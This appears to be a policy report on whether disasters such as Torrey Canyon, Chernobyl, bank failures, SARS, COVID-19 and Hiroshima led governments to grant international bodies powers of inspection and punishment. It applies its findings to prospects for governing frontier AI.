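On 18 March 1967 the Torrey Canyon, a Liberian-registered tanker, ran aground off Cornwall with about 119,000 tonnes of crude oil. British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn off the remaining oil. The wreck lay outside British territorial waters, so Britain's right to destroy it was uncertain. According to Rares in *Ships that changed the law*, people whose beaches and boats the oil had fouled had difficulty finding a court with jurisdiction, finding a law that covered the damage, and overcoming the shipowner's right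 to limit what it paid.

A 1954 treaty already restricted the deliberate dumping of oil at sea but did little about wrecks. The UN's shipping agency, now called the International Maritime Organization (IMO), held an extraordinary meeting within two months of the grounding, according to Marine Link. The IMO also set up a legal committee that soon became permanent.

In November 1969, 32 months after the wreck, governments adopted two conventions. The Intervention Convention lets a coastal state act on the high seas against a damaged ship that threatens its shore with oil. IMO's *International Convention Relating to Intervention on the High Seas* lists the limits: the state must consult the country where the ship is registered, do no more than necessary, and pay compensation if it goes too far. Warships are exempt. The Civil Liability Convention makes the shipowner pay for spill damage even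 without proof of fault, with a few exceptions, according to IMO's *International Convention on Civil Liability for Oil Pollution Damage (CLC)*. Both took effect in 1975.

The Intervention Convention gives governments an unusually strong power, since it lets them seize or sink a foreign company's property outside their own territory. But the power belongs to the threatened country, not to any international body.

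Rules to prevent pollution took longer. Governments adopted the main treaty, known as MARPOL, in November 1973. To take effect, it needed ratification by 15 states that together had at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. By 1976 only three states had ratified it, with less than 1% of the tonnage. IMO's *History of MARPOL* credits a run of tanker accidents in 1976 and 1977 with prompting a protocol in 1978 that absorbed the stalled treaty. The protocol gave states extra time to apply the rules on chemicals, which many had found too demanding. The oil rules took effect in October 1983, sixteen and a half years after the grounding of the Torrey Canyon, which had led to the negotiation.

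### Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. Other governments learned of it two days later, when workers at a Swedish power station set off radiation alarms and Sweden asked Moscow for an explanation. No treaty required the Soviet Union to tell its neighbours. The IAEA had published guidelines in 1984 and 1985 on reporting accidents and on emergency help, but they were voluntary.

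Experts turned those guidelines into two draft conventions in four weeks that summer, and governments adopted both on 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion. The first requires states to report any nuclear accident that could send dangerous radiation across a border. It took effect in October because it needed only three states to accept it. The second, which sets out how states ask for and offer help, took effect the following February. The duty to report does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, although the nuclear powers said they would report those voluntarily.

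Wilkinson and colleagues argue that Chernobyl forced through cooperation that the Cold War had blocked, and that it helped to have the IAEA as a place to negotiate. Their argument fits the duty to report accidents, but governments did not accept binding duties on reactor safety for another eight years. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, and Western governments were worried about the ageing Soviet-designed reactors in its former territory and in eastern Europe. The Convention on Nuclear Safety opened for signature in September 1994.

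That convention requires each country to have an independent regulator, license its nuclear power stations and assess their safety. Every three years or so, governments report on their progress and question each other about the reports. Even after the worst accident in the history of nuclear power, governments agreed only to general principles and left detailed standards to national regulators. The convention includes no penalties or compulsory inspections, so the IAEA, which can enter a power station to measure its uranium, needs an invitation to examine the cooling pumps.

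### Bank failures

German regulators closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a bank in Cologne, on the afternoon of 26 June 1974, after it lost heavily on currency trades. Other banks had already paid it German marks that day, but they never received the dollars they were due in New York, where it was still morning when the bank closed.

Supervisors in several European countries had been meeting informally since 1972, but no forum covered all the main financial centres. By the end of 1974, the central bank governors of ten leading economies had agreed to create one, now called the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. Its first important agreement, in 1975, divided responsibility for supervising banks that operate abroad. The committee has never had legal authority over its members, and its standards take effect only when national authorities adopt them. It also did not quickly fix the problem that had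 hurt Herstatt's trading partners, who paid their side of currency trades but did not receive the other side when the bank failed. Banks opened a system that settles both sides at once in 2002, 28 years after the failure.

The 2007–08 financial crisis followed a similar course on a much larger scale. Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, failed on 15 September 2008. At a summit in London in April 2009, the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, turned the Financial Stability Forum into the Financial Stability Board. Governments had set up the Forum in 1999 after the Asian financial crisis. The Board had more members and a broader mandate, and its members agreed to review each other's rules. It was still not based on a treaty and could not compel anyone.

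The Basel Committee rewrote its standards for bank capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. It published the new version, Basel III, in December 2010. The rules compare capital with risk-weighted assets, a total that counts a risky loan for more than a safe one:

minimum capital = required ratio × risk-weighted assets

The old rules required banks to hold best-quality capital equal to about 2% of their risk-weighted assets. Basel III requires 4.5%, plus a buffer of 2.5% that a bank may use in bad times. A bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets used to need €2 billion of this capital and now needs €7 billion, including the buffer. If it dips into the buffer, its national supervisor limits its dividends and bonuses. The largest international banks have to hold more.

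National supervisors can enforce these demanding changes by restricting a bank's business or taking away its licence, but the committee itself can only criticise. In 2014 it judged the European Union's version of the capital rules "materially non-compliant", and no penalty followed. Wilkinson and colleagues also point out that poorer countries had little say in the new rules, although the crisis hit them too.

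The two bodies and the Basel standards all began without a treaty. According to Microsoft's collection of studies, formal treaties were easier to agree at the end of the Second World War than they are now, and governments today rely on a mixture of formal and informal bodies. Starting informally saved time and meant that no parliament had to ratify the arrangements.

### SARS and COVID-19

SARS, a severe respiratory disease, began spreading in southern China in November 2002. China told the World Health Organization (WHO) about it in February 2003, after the agency had heard rumours from other sources. The International Health Regulations, the WHO's binding rules on disease control, did not require China to report it because they covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. The WHO issued a global alert in March, and by the summer the disease had killed nearly 800 people.

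The WHO's members had decided to revise the regulations in 1995, after outbreaks of plague in India and Ebola in Zaire, but made slow progress until SARS made the work more urgent. They adopted the new text in May 2005, 26 months after the global alert, and it took effect in June 2007.

A government must now report any event that may be an international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. The WHO can follow up press reports and other unofficial information, and its Director-General can declare an emergency even if the affected country objects. This gives the WHO significant power, because a declaration can cost a country a great deal in trade and tourism. But WHO staff still need permission to visit an outbreak, and a government that hides one faces no penalty under the regulations.

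COVID-19 tested those rules. The WHO declared an emergency on 30 January 2020. The official death count is more than 7 million, and Wilkinson and colleagues cite estimates of 19.2 million to 36.3 million excess deaths. In May 2021 an independent panel led by two former heads of government, Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, recommended giving the WHO the power to investigate outbreaks in any country, with access to sites at short notice, but governments did not do so.

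WHO member states amended the International Health Regulations in June 2024. The amendments created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee to help countries carry out their duties under the regulations. They took effect for most members in September 2025. The United States rejected them and has since left the WHO.

Governments also negotiated a separate Pandemic Agreement. Health Policy Watch's *The Pandemic Agreement Is Adopted* reports that 124 countries voted for it in committee, with none against and 11 abstentions, and that the full assembly adopted it by consensus on 20 May 2025. The agreement gives the WHO no authority to change national laws or to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination. Countries cannot sign it until they adopt an annex on sharing pathogens, and it will then need 60 ratifications, according to IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic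 Agreement*.

The annex has become the main obstacle. Rich countries want laboratories everywhere to upload the genetic sequences of new pathogens quickly, so that companies can start work on vaccines. Poorer countries, many of which waited a long time for COVID-19 vaccines, want a guaranteed share of the products in return. NPR's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) reports that rich countries have accepted that 20% of the vaccines made in a pandemic should go to the WHO. But these countries say that making researchers sign a contract before seeing the data would slow the science. One compromise would leave the data open and attach the conditions to any product a company later sells. Critics say a company with a finished vaccine could refuse to sign.

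In the resolution that adopted the agreement, reproduced by "The World and Japan" Database (2025), the assembly asked for the annex in time for its May 2026 meeting. Negotiators missed that date. In November 2026 they were aiming for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). By then more than seven years will have passed since the emergency began.

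### Comparing the results

The table counts months from the event to the signing or adoption of each agreement, and then to its entry into force. The count starts at the bank's failure for Lehman and at the WHO's alerts for the two diseases. The last two rows cover weapons treaties that people often trace to a shock. "Inspection" and "penalty" show who holds those powers under each agreement.

| Event | Result | Months to signature or adoption | Months to entry into force | Binding? | Inspection | Penalty |
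|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic, 1912 | Ship safety convention, 1914 | 21 | Never | Not in force | Each ship's own government | National law |
| Torrey Canyon, 1967 | Intervention and liability conventions, 1969 | 32 | 98 and 99 | Yes | None | Coastal states may act against the ship; the owner pays damages |
| Torrey Canyon, 1967 | MARPOL, 1973, with its 1978 protocol | 79 | 198 | Yes | Flag and port states | National law |
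| Chernobyl, 1986 | Notification and assistance conventions, 1986 | 5 | 6 and 10 | Yes | None | None |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Convention on Nuclear Safety, 1994 | 101 | 126 | Yes | Peer review of reports | None |
| Herstatt, 1974 | Basel Committee | 6 | No treaty | No | None | None |
| Lehman Brothers, 2008 | Financial Stability Board | 7 | No treaty | No | Peer review | None |
| Lehman Brothers, 2008 | Basel III | 27 | 52, in stages | Through national law | National supervisors | National supervisors |
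| SARS, 2003 | Health regulations, 2005 | 26 | 51 | Yes, unless a state opts out | Only with consent | None |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Amended health regulations, 2024 | 52 | 68 | Yes, unless a state opts out | Only with consent | None |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | 64; not yet open for signature | Not in force | Not yet | None | None |
| Iraq's secret programme, 1991 | Additional Protocol, 1997 | 71 | 77, for the first state | Yes, for states that accept it | IAEA inspectors | No new ones; referral to the Security Council |
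| Halabja, 1988 | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | 58 | 109 | Yes | OPCW inspectors, including challenge inspections | Loss of members' rights |

Most of the disasters led to binding agreements, which supports the Chatham House claim reasonably well. The bolder claim about inspection and punishment has much less support. International inspectors gained a right of entry in only two of the thirteen cases in the table, both involving weapons. After shipwrecks, a reactor explosion, bank failures and epidemics, governments accepted duties to report, common standards and peer reviews. Any powers to inspect ships or punish banks belong to national officials.

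The Chemical Weapons Convention is the only agreement in the table that lets an international body impose its own penalty. It is also the weakest example of a disaster leading to new international powers, because the superpowers' dispute over inspections had begun to ease before the attack on Halabja.

Less demanding measures were generally completed sooner. The three quickest took five to seven months: a pair of conventions on reporting accidents and sending help, a committee, and an upgraded forum without legal powers. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which affected national policy more, took over eight years. Thirteen rows are too few to establish a rule. The Basel III standards were both demanding and fairly quick, but they relied on supervisors who already had power over banks in their own countries.

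Drafters can partly control how soon a treaty takes effect by setting how much participation it requires. The Chernobyl reporting convention required only three states to join and took effect within a month of adoption. MARPOL required states with half the world's shipping, which made it more useful once it took effect but let large shipping nations delay it. A treaty on frontier AI with a low threshold could take effect quickly, but it would not achieve much until the countries with the leading developers joined.

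The number of deaths explains little about which disasters led to new international powers. The Herstatt bank failure killed nobody but led to a new institution in six months, while COVID-19 killed millions and has yet to produce an agreement that countries can sign. Preparation seems to have mattered more. Negotiators had the IAEA's guidelines after Chernobyl, the Financial Stability Forum after Lehman, and a revision of the International Health Regulations already under way when SARS appeared. But these were mostly for reporting and coordination. When the Clark and Johnson Sirleaf panel put forward a plan for inspectors in 2021, governments turned it down, even though the pandemic was still going on.

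## Which were created without a disaster, and which disasters produced none?

This report has so far compared only agreements that followed a shock, which creates selection bias. A doctor who studied only patients who took a pill and recovered would learn nothing about those who recovered without it, or who took it and died. Wilkinson and colleagues face the same problem. Their case studies (the financial crisis, WannaCry and COVID-19) are varied, but all three are crises. Comparing them may show why some responses went better than others, but not whether governments can act without a crisis.

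A fair test also has to include agreements made without a disaster and disasters that led to no agreement. In this table, a disaster means serious harm from the hazard the rules address, within about ten years before governments acted.

| | Governments accepted binding rules | Governments accepted none, or very little |
|---|---|---|
| **After a disaster** | Oil spill conventions (Torrey Canyon); duty to report nuclear accidents (Chernobyl); revised health regulations (SARS) | International control of atomic energy (Hiroshima); chemical plant safety (Bhopal); stricter reactor rules (Fukushima); cyberattacks (WannaCry); biological weapons inspection (the 2001 anthrax letters) |
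| **Without a disaster** | Aviation convention, 1944; IAEA Statute, 1956; Antarctic Treaty, 1959; Outer Space Treaty, 1967; NPT, 1968; Biological Weapons Convention, 1972; blinding laser ban, 1995 | Common shipping rules, discussed in Washington in 1889; a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons, discussed since 1993 |

Disasters are neither necessary nor sufficient for binding rules. The table lists several binding rules made without a disaster, and several disasters that led to none.

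Disasters could make binding rules more likely even if most such rules were adopted without one. Suppose that 5 out of 20 disasters led to binding rules, and that governments also adopted such rules in 8 out of 400 years without a disaster. The rate would be 25% after disasters and 2% in the other years. Nobody can calculate the real rates, because that would require counting the treaties that nobody proposed.

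### Agreements without a disaster

In December 1944, 52 countries signed the aviation convention in Chicago without an air crash to prompt them. The war had produced long-range aircraft and new airfields, and governments wanted to settle who could fly where before peacetime traffic grew. Under the convention, ICAO's Council can rule on disputes, members must close their airspace to an airline that defies a final ruling, and a government in default loses its vote. The Council first decided a dispute on its merits in May 2025, when it ruled against Russia over the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17.

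President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in a speech in December 1953, four months after the Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear device. The agency would help countries use nuclear energy peacefully. Governments could receive material and training if they let inspectors check how they used them. In October 1956, 81 countries approved the agency's Statute, which took effect the following July, ten weeks before the Windscale fire, Britain's worst reactor accident. The agency is still a doubtful example of acting before a disaster, because the bombing of Hiroshima came only eleven years before the Statute was approved, and fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test had sickened a Japanese fishing crew in 1954.

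The Antarctic Treaty has some of the broadest inspection rights of any treaty. Twelve countries signed it in 1959, after their scientists had worked together in Antarctica during an international research year. It bans military bases and nuclear explosions, and its leading members may send observers to any station at any time. Britain, Argentina and Chile claimed overlapping territory, and Argentine troops had fired over the heads of a British party in 1952, but no country had much of military value on the continent to hide.

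Near misses probably helped produce the two treaties of the late 1960s. An American nuclear test in space damaged several satellites in July 1962, and the Cuban missile crisis followed in October. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit and lets members visit each other's bases on the Moon, though no country has built one yet.

The NPT is more important because it made international inspection compulsory for most of the world. Ireland had raised the idea in 1958, and the General Assembly unanimously endorsed it in December 1961, ten months before the Cuban missile crisis. The crisis and China's first nuclear test in 1964 then gave the superpowers stronger reasons to conclude the treaty. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites a similar argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy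 the other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading.

The 1995 ban on blinding lasers comes closest to a rule created by foresight alone. The Red Cross and Human Rights Watch campaigned against these weapons before any army had used them widely, though a Chinese company was already offering one for sale. The protocol bans using or transferring lasers designed to blind people permanently, but not developing them. Armies kept the lasers they used to measure distances and guide bombs.

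| Agreement | War or near miss in the background | Who may inspect | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation convention, 1944 | Second World War | ICAO auditors, since 1999 | Closed airspace; loss of votes |
| IAEA Statute, 1956 | Hiroshima; hydrogen bomb tests | IAEA staff, at projects the agency assists | Loss of assistance and membership rights |
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Rival territorial claims | Other members | None |
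| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Cuban crisis; nuclear tests in space | Other members, on the Moon and planets | None |
| NPT, 1968 | Cuban crisis; China's first test | IAEA staff | None of its own; the IAEA's apply |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | None close in time | Nobody | None |
| Blinding laser ban, 1995 | None | Nobody | None |

Counting near misses as disasters would make the claim that enforcement powers usually follow disasters fit more cases, but it would also make the claim hard to disprove, because few years of the Cold War passed without a frightening incident that someone could later describe as the cause of a treaty.

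### Was the ozone hole a disaster?

The origin of the Montreal Protocol is harder to classify. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet light. Several countries banned most CFC aerosols over the next few years. In March 1985 governments adopted a convention in Vienna that provided for research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs.

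In May 1985, two months after governments signed the Vienna Convention on protecting the ozone layer, British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40% since the 1970s. In September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve CFC use by the end of the century. The order of events suggests that the discovery of the ozone hole led governments to strengthen a weak agreement.

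Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, disagreed, later writing that the negotiators had deliberately set the ozone hole aside because scientists could not yet explain it. Research aircraft were still collecting the decisive evidence against CFCs when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. DuPont, the largest producer, had announced its support for limits in 1986.

The ozone hole seems better described as a scientific warning than as a disaster, since nobody had yet counted any victims, though pictures of it surely frightened voters. Once the evidence was firm, governments met in London in 1990 and agreed to phase out the main CFCs completely. An alarming measurement can therefore have some of the political effect of a disaster, at least when companies can sell a substitute.

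### Hiroshima and the Baruch Plan

The atomic bombs that the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of the year. In January 1946 the new UN General Assembly set up a commission to propose international controls on atomic energy.

By March, American experts had a detailed plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer helped to write. The report assumed that inspectors alone could not stop governments from misusing their own nuclear plants. It proposed an international authority that would own the raw material and run every dangerous plant. The authority would spread the plants among countries so that no single country gained too much if the system collapsed.

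President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal, and Baruch made it tougher. His speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the proposed authority, which would manage or own all dangerous atomic activities and license and inspect the rest. Only the authority could research atomic explosives. This would simplify inspection, because any dangerous plant outside the authority's control would be illegal, whatever its owner said it was for.

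Baruch wanted fixed penalties for five offences, including possessing a bomb, seizing one of the authority's plants and interfering with its work. He also proposed suspending the Security Council veto in these cases: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements." He argued that a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, which left little time for debate. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working.

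Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the reverse. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own law, and the veto would stay.

The order of these steps mattered because either side could be left exposed if the deal broke down halfway. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet uranium while the United States still had its bombs. If the talks then failed, the United States would have lost little and learned a great deal about Soviet uranium. Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium reserves, and that Baruch was asking to see both first. Gromyko's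 plan had the opposite fault, because the United States would have had to disarm before it knew whether the controls worked.

The commission adopted a report based on the American plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* that Gromyko accepted that inspectors could make routine decisions by majority vote, but not that the great powers should lose their veto over sanctions. In a message to Congress, Truman noted that the General Assembly had unanimously backed inspection free of any veto in its daily operations, but acknowledged that the problem of enforcement "must still be resolved" (Truman Library, 1947).

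This near-agreement on inspection may have been less genuine than it looked. Soviet cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that in November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. But in August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given it up.

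Soviet diplomats also objected to international ownership. A parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand quotes another delegate, Andrei Vyshinsky, complaining that the authority could "paralyse the development of many countries". He expected the United States to dominate it through a majority of votes, which was a reasonable fear in 1946, when the United States could count on the support of most UN members.

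The Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council, and by early 1947 it was "a dead letter", according to the US Department of Energy. The General Assembly endorsed it by 40 votes to 6 in November 1948, according to a US government chronology published by the human rights organisation ICAAD. The vote had no effect, and in September 1949 Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb.

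Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more causes than it needed. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would have exposed the Soviet Union to spying. Many American officials also wanted to keep the bomb to deter the larger Soviet army in Europe. The veto dispute probably mattered less than Baruch thought, since the only real way to punish a great power was war. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that this is a single case, and that one different decision might have changed the outcome. Still, governments failed to agree even with the shock, public support and a detailed plan.

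### Bhopal, Fukushima and WannaCry

Three later disasters caused less rivalry between great powers but produced few binding rules. On the night of 2 December 1984, toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, controlled by the American company Union Carbide. Indian authorities eventually recognised more than 5,000 deaths, and campaigners put the toll several times higher. India and the United States passed new laws in 1986. The International Labour Organization adopted a convention on major industrial accidents in 1993, but only about twenty countries have ratified it, and it does not set up an international inspectorate.

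A New York judge sent the Bhopal victims' claims back to India, where Union Carbide settled in 1989 for $470 million. The gas had stayed inside one country, so other governments could treat the disaster as India's problem. Chernobyl's fallout crossed borders, which helps explain why governments acted much faster after that accident.

When the Fukushima accident happened in March 2011, governments already had the Convention on Nuclear Safety and needed only to strengthen it. Switzerland proposed an amendment that would have required new reactors to be able to avoid long-term contamination of the surrounding land. Owners of existing reactors would have had to look for improvements that served the same objective, which could be expensive. The United States and Russia were among the countries that opposed the amendment. At a conference in Vienna in February 2015, governments dropped it and adopted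 a declaration with similar aims but no legal force. American officials argued that ratifying an amendment would take years and leave countries under different rules in the meantime.

WannaCry was ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, according to Wilkinson and colleagues. It cost Britain's health service £92 million and forced hospitals to cancel operations. On the first evening, an independent researcher stopped it spreading by buying a web address. Investigators later linked the attack to North Korea.

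Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the WannaCry ransomware attack led to "minimal international governance", which they attribute to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or a prepared response. They credit the attack with clarifying that governments should not attack hospitals and other vital services, but the UN norms they cite date from 2015, two years before it. The month after the attack, a UN expert group failed to agree on further rules. Any punishment came from individual governments and the European Union. The United States charged a North Korean programmer in 2018, and the EU sanctioned a North Korean company in 2020.

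### Biological weapons

Governments created the Biological Weapons Convention without a disaster to prompt them, but it does not provide for inspections. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, partly because his advisers saw little military use for such weapons when the country had nuclear ones. Britain had already proposed a treaty separate from the stalled talks on chemical weapons. The Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory, and under the treaty signed in 1972 a state can take a complaint only to the UN Security Council.

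The discovery of the Soviet and Iraqi biological weapons programmes persuaded governments to try again. From 1995 they negotiated a protocol that would have required declarations from high-risk laboratories, allowed visits to some of them and created a procedure for investigating suspected breaches. The chairman circulated a complete draft of about 200 pages in spring 2001. On 25 July the United States rejected it, saying that it would expose defence research and companies' secrets without catching cheats. The objection had some merit, because a weapons programme can use the same small equipment as a vaccine laboratory.

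Eight weeks later someone began mailing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. The letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. The attacks did not rescue the agreement, although the conditions for a shock to do so seemed ideal, since the draft was only months old and the victims lived in the country that had rejected it. In December the United States tried to end the negotiators' mandate altogether, and the members' review conference adjourned for a year without a result.

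American officials saw the letters as terrorism, while the protocol was mainly about governments. The FBI later concluded that a scientist at an American army laboratory had sent the letters. In 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the exposure of a Pakistani nuclear smuggling network, the Security Council ordered every state to keep biological, chemical and nuclear weapons from terrorists. The order is binding, but the committee that monitors compliance relies on national reports and has no inspectors.

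Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) set up a new working group in 2022 to look at verification, among other subjects. It was due to finish in December 2025 but did not, according to Guthrie, who writes daily reports on the talks. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes the next attempt, in August 2026. On the first day, delegates refused to confirm wording that they had accepted informally, and the chair, "really disappointed", sent them home early. By the next morning they had agreed on 90.6% of the draft report, but none of it counts until they accept the whole report.

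The group needs consensus, so any member can block an agreement. Iran and Russia had objected at earlier sessions, and in August the United States questioned the phrase "legally-binding" in the passage on verification. The chair also set aside disputes about economic sanctions and about whether new bodies would need consensus to act. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports progress on a body to review scientific advances, but continuing disagreement over export controls on biological materials and equipment.

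The last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. If it succeeds, the members' review conference in 2027 will receive recommendations. The review conference after that is not due until 2032. Pugwash's *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (2026) calls for a standing institution and a verification regime, but governments would still have to agree on how inspections would work.

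### Treaties, inspection and punishment

Governments have made binding treaties without a disaster when they had to give up little, as with blinding lasers, or when members gained something they wanted, such as air routes or nuclear technology. The claim that governments act only after disasters is therefore wrong for treaties in general. Chatham House's more cautious claim, that lasting arrangements "rarely" come from foresight alone, is better supported, because war, rivalry or a near miss influenced most of the agreements that no disaster prompted.

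Inspection powers fit the pattern of following disasters even less well. The NPT brought international inspectors into more countries than any agreement that followed a disaster. International inspectors gained no right of entry after Bhopal, Fukushima or WannaCry. The main counterevidence is the Additional Protocol, which widened the IAEA's access after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme. That was a failure of inspection with no nuclear casualties, so it is better evidence that inspection powers follow shocks than that they follow disasters.

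The claim that enforcement powers follow disasters is best supported for powers to punish. Some bodies, including the IAEA and ICAO, gained penalties without a disaster, but these penalties mostly withdraw the benefits of cooperation. Governments have twice given a worldwide body authority to act against a state that had done nothing to the states punishing it, and both times they had just fought a world war. The League of Nations, founded in 1920, could call for economic sanctions, and used them against Italy in 1935 but failed to save Ethiopia. The UN Charter of June 1945 gave the Security Council its powers over sanctions and force. A year later, Baruch asked the permanent members to give up their veto for atomic weapons, and the Soviet Union refused even though the war and Hiroshima were recent.

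## Why do governments grant such powers after a shock?

A good explanation of why shocks lead to new powers has to account for both the UN Charter and the failure of the Baruch Plan soon afterwards. Political scientists have offered several explanations, mostly developed for national politics, and they differ on what a shock changes.

### Four explanations

The American political scientist John Kingdon built his theory from interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, describes three streams in the theory that mostly flow separately: problems people want solved, solutions experts have already worked out, and the political mood. A "policy window" opens briefly when someone can join all three. Kingdon called people who wait for such a moment with a proposal ready "policy entrepreneurs".

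This theory predicts that a disaster will not lead to new rules if nobody has a workable proposal or if the politics are hostile. After Chernobyl, negotiators had the IAEA's guidelines and governments willing to use them, whereas after Hiroshima they had a detailed plan but no agreement between the superpowers. Advocates also tend to attach the solution they already favour to whatever disaster occurs, so the resulting rule may do little about its cause. A treaty is harder to achieve because a workable proposal and favourable politics must coincide in several countries at once.

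Thomas Birkland narrowed Kingdon's idea of a focusing event to something sudden, rare and harmful that officials and the public learn about at the same time. How visible the harm is matters a great deal. *After Disaster* contrasts the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, which ended a fourteen-year deadlock in the US Congress over oil-spill law, with the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island. The reactor accident had few visible effects, and it led to less change because nuclear politics was already polarised. An AI failure inside a data centre might also have too few visible effects to prompt much change.

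In the 2019 paper, Birkland calls his earlier theory too mechanical. He now thinks an event can break a deadlock or speed up a trend but cannot create a policy by itself. Opponents can also delay action until the public notices what the remedy would cost. Researchers can tell only afterward how much attention an event drew, so the theory is of limited use for predicting which AI accident would lead to change.

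Other scholars start by asking why policy usually stays the same. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarises the answer that Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones gave in 1993. A small group often controls both how people define an issue and who gets a say in it, and policy changes when that monopoly breaks down. In *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), Capoccia and Kelemen examine the periods when this kind of stability gives way. They define a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome. Those choices are hard to undo afterwards.

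Critical juncture theory predicts that whatever governments choose in the first months after a shock will last, flaws included, as the Security Council veto has. Its proponents also argue that a juncture can end with no change, and that leaving these "near misses" out of a study introduces selection bias.

In *After Victory* (2001), John Ikenberry argues that a major war can leave one state far stronger than the rest, and that the winner may then accept limits on its own power through institutions. Weaker states get some protection, and the winner gets an order that may outlast its dominance. If he is right, international institutions should gain their strongest powers after great wars rather than accidents, because even a deadly accident rarely changes which state is strongest. The League of Nations and the United Nations fit this pattern well. An AI disaster that left the United States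 and China about as powerful as before would lack the shift in power on which Ikenberry's argument depends.

Even a war may not be enough to make governments accept limits. The policy analyst Anton Leicht notes in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that the naval arms race continued for four years after the First World War. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 became possible when Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships. The signatories were responding to mounting costs, a motive that none of the theories about sudden events would have predicted.

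### What researchers have tested

*Upsetting the agenda* (Alexandrova, 2015) measured how often shocks abroad reach the agenda of the European Council, the regular meeting of EU heads of government. The study combined databases of disasters, armed conflicts and terrorist attacks outside the European Union from 1975 to 2012. It counted disasters that killed at least 1,000 people or affected at least 10,000, and terrorist attacks that killed or injured at least 100. Alexandrova then searched the European Council's official conclusions for mentions of the resulting 4,725 potential focusing events.

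They mentioned 97, or about 2%. They mentioned 7.2% of wars and terrorist attacks, but only 0.5% of natural disasters and industrial accidents. Each extra thousand deaths raised the odds of a mention by about 4% for violent events and by less than 1% for disasters. Location mattered more. The study's coefficients imply that the odds were about seven times as high for violence in a neighbouring country as for violence elsewhere. Chernobyl was the only disaster in the neighbourhood to reach the agenda.

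Competition for attention also mattered. The earthquake in Haiti in January 2010 killed over 200,000 people, but the leaders did not discuss it at their next summit, which they devoted to Greek debt. Another crisis could likewise draw attention away from an AI disaster. The results also suggest that leaders would notice an attack using AI more readily than an accident, which would favour security rules over safety rules. But a mention in a summit document is only the first step towards a treaty, and most of these events happened far from the leaders.

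In *COVID‐19 and Policy Responses by International Organizations*, Debre and Dijkstra (2021) studied how 75 major international organisations responded to the pandemic. They searched the organisations' websites for activities between March and June 2020 and scored each response on a six-point scale, from no reaction to new tasks with new tools. They then used a regression to identify which organisational features were associated with higher scores.

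| Response in the first months | Organisations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None, or only statements | 22 | The International Whaling Commission did not respond |
| Existing tasks and tools | 35 | The Universal Postal Union shared expertise on disrupted mail |
| New tasks or tools | 18 | The International Monetary Fund created short-term credit lines |

Organisations with large secretariats were the most likely to expand, probably because they could move staff to the crisis and write proposals quickly. Debre and Dijkstra add, in a summary for the LSE COVID-19 blog, that formal authority mattered much less than the capacity to respond. The expansions they describe were mostly loans, relief and medical supplies, which members had good reason to welcome. This leaves open whether a large staff would also help an organisation gain powers to inspect or punish its members.

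### A simple model of consent

The theories fit together more easily if we look at the choice facing a single government. Suppose it is deciding whether to accept a new international power. It should consent if:

p × L × r > C

Here p is the government's estimate of the probability that the harm will occur without the new power. L is the loss the country would suffer, r is the share of the risk that the new power would remove, and C is the sovereignty and advantage over rivals that the country would give up.

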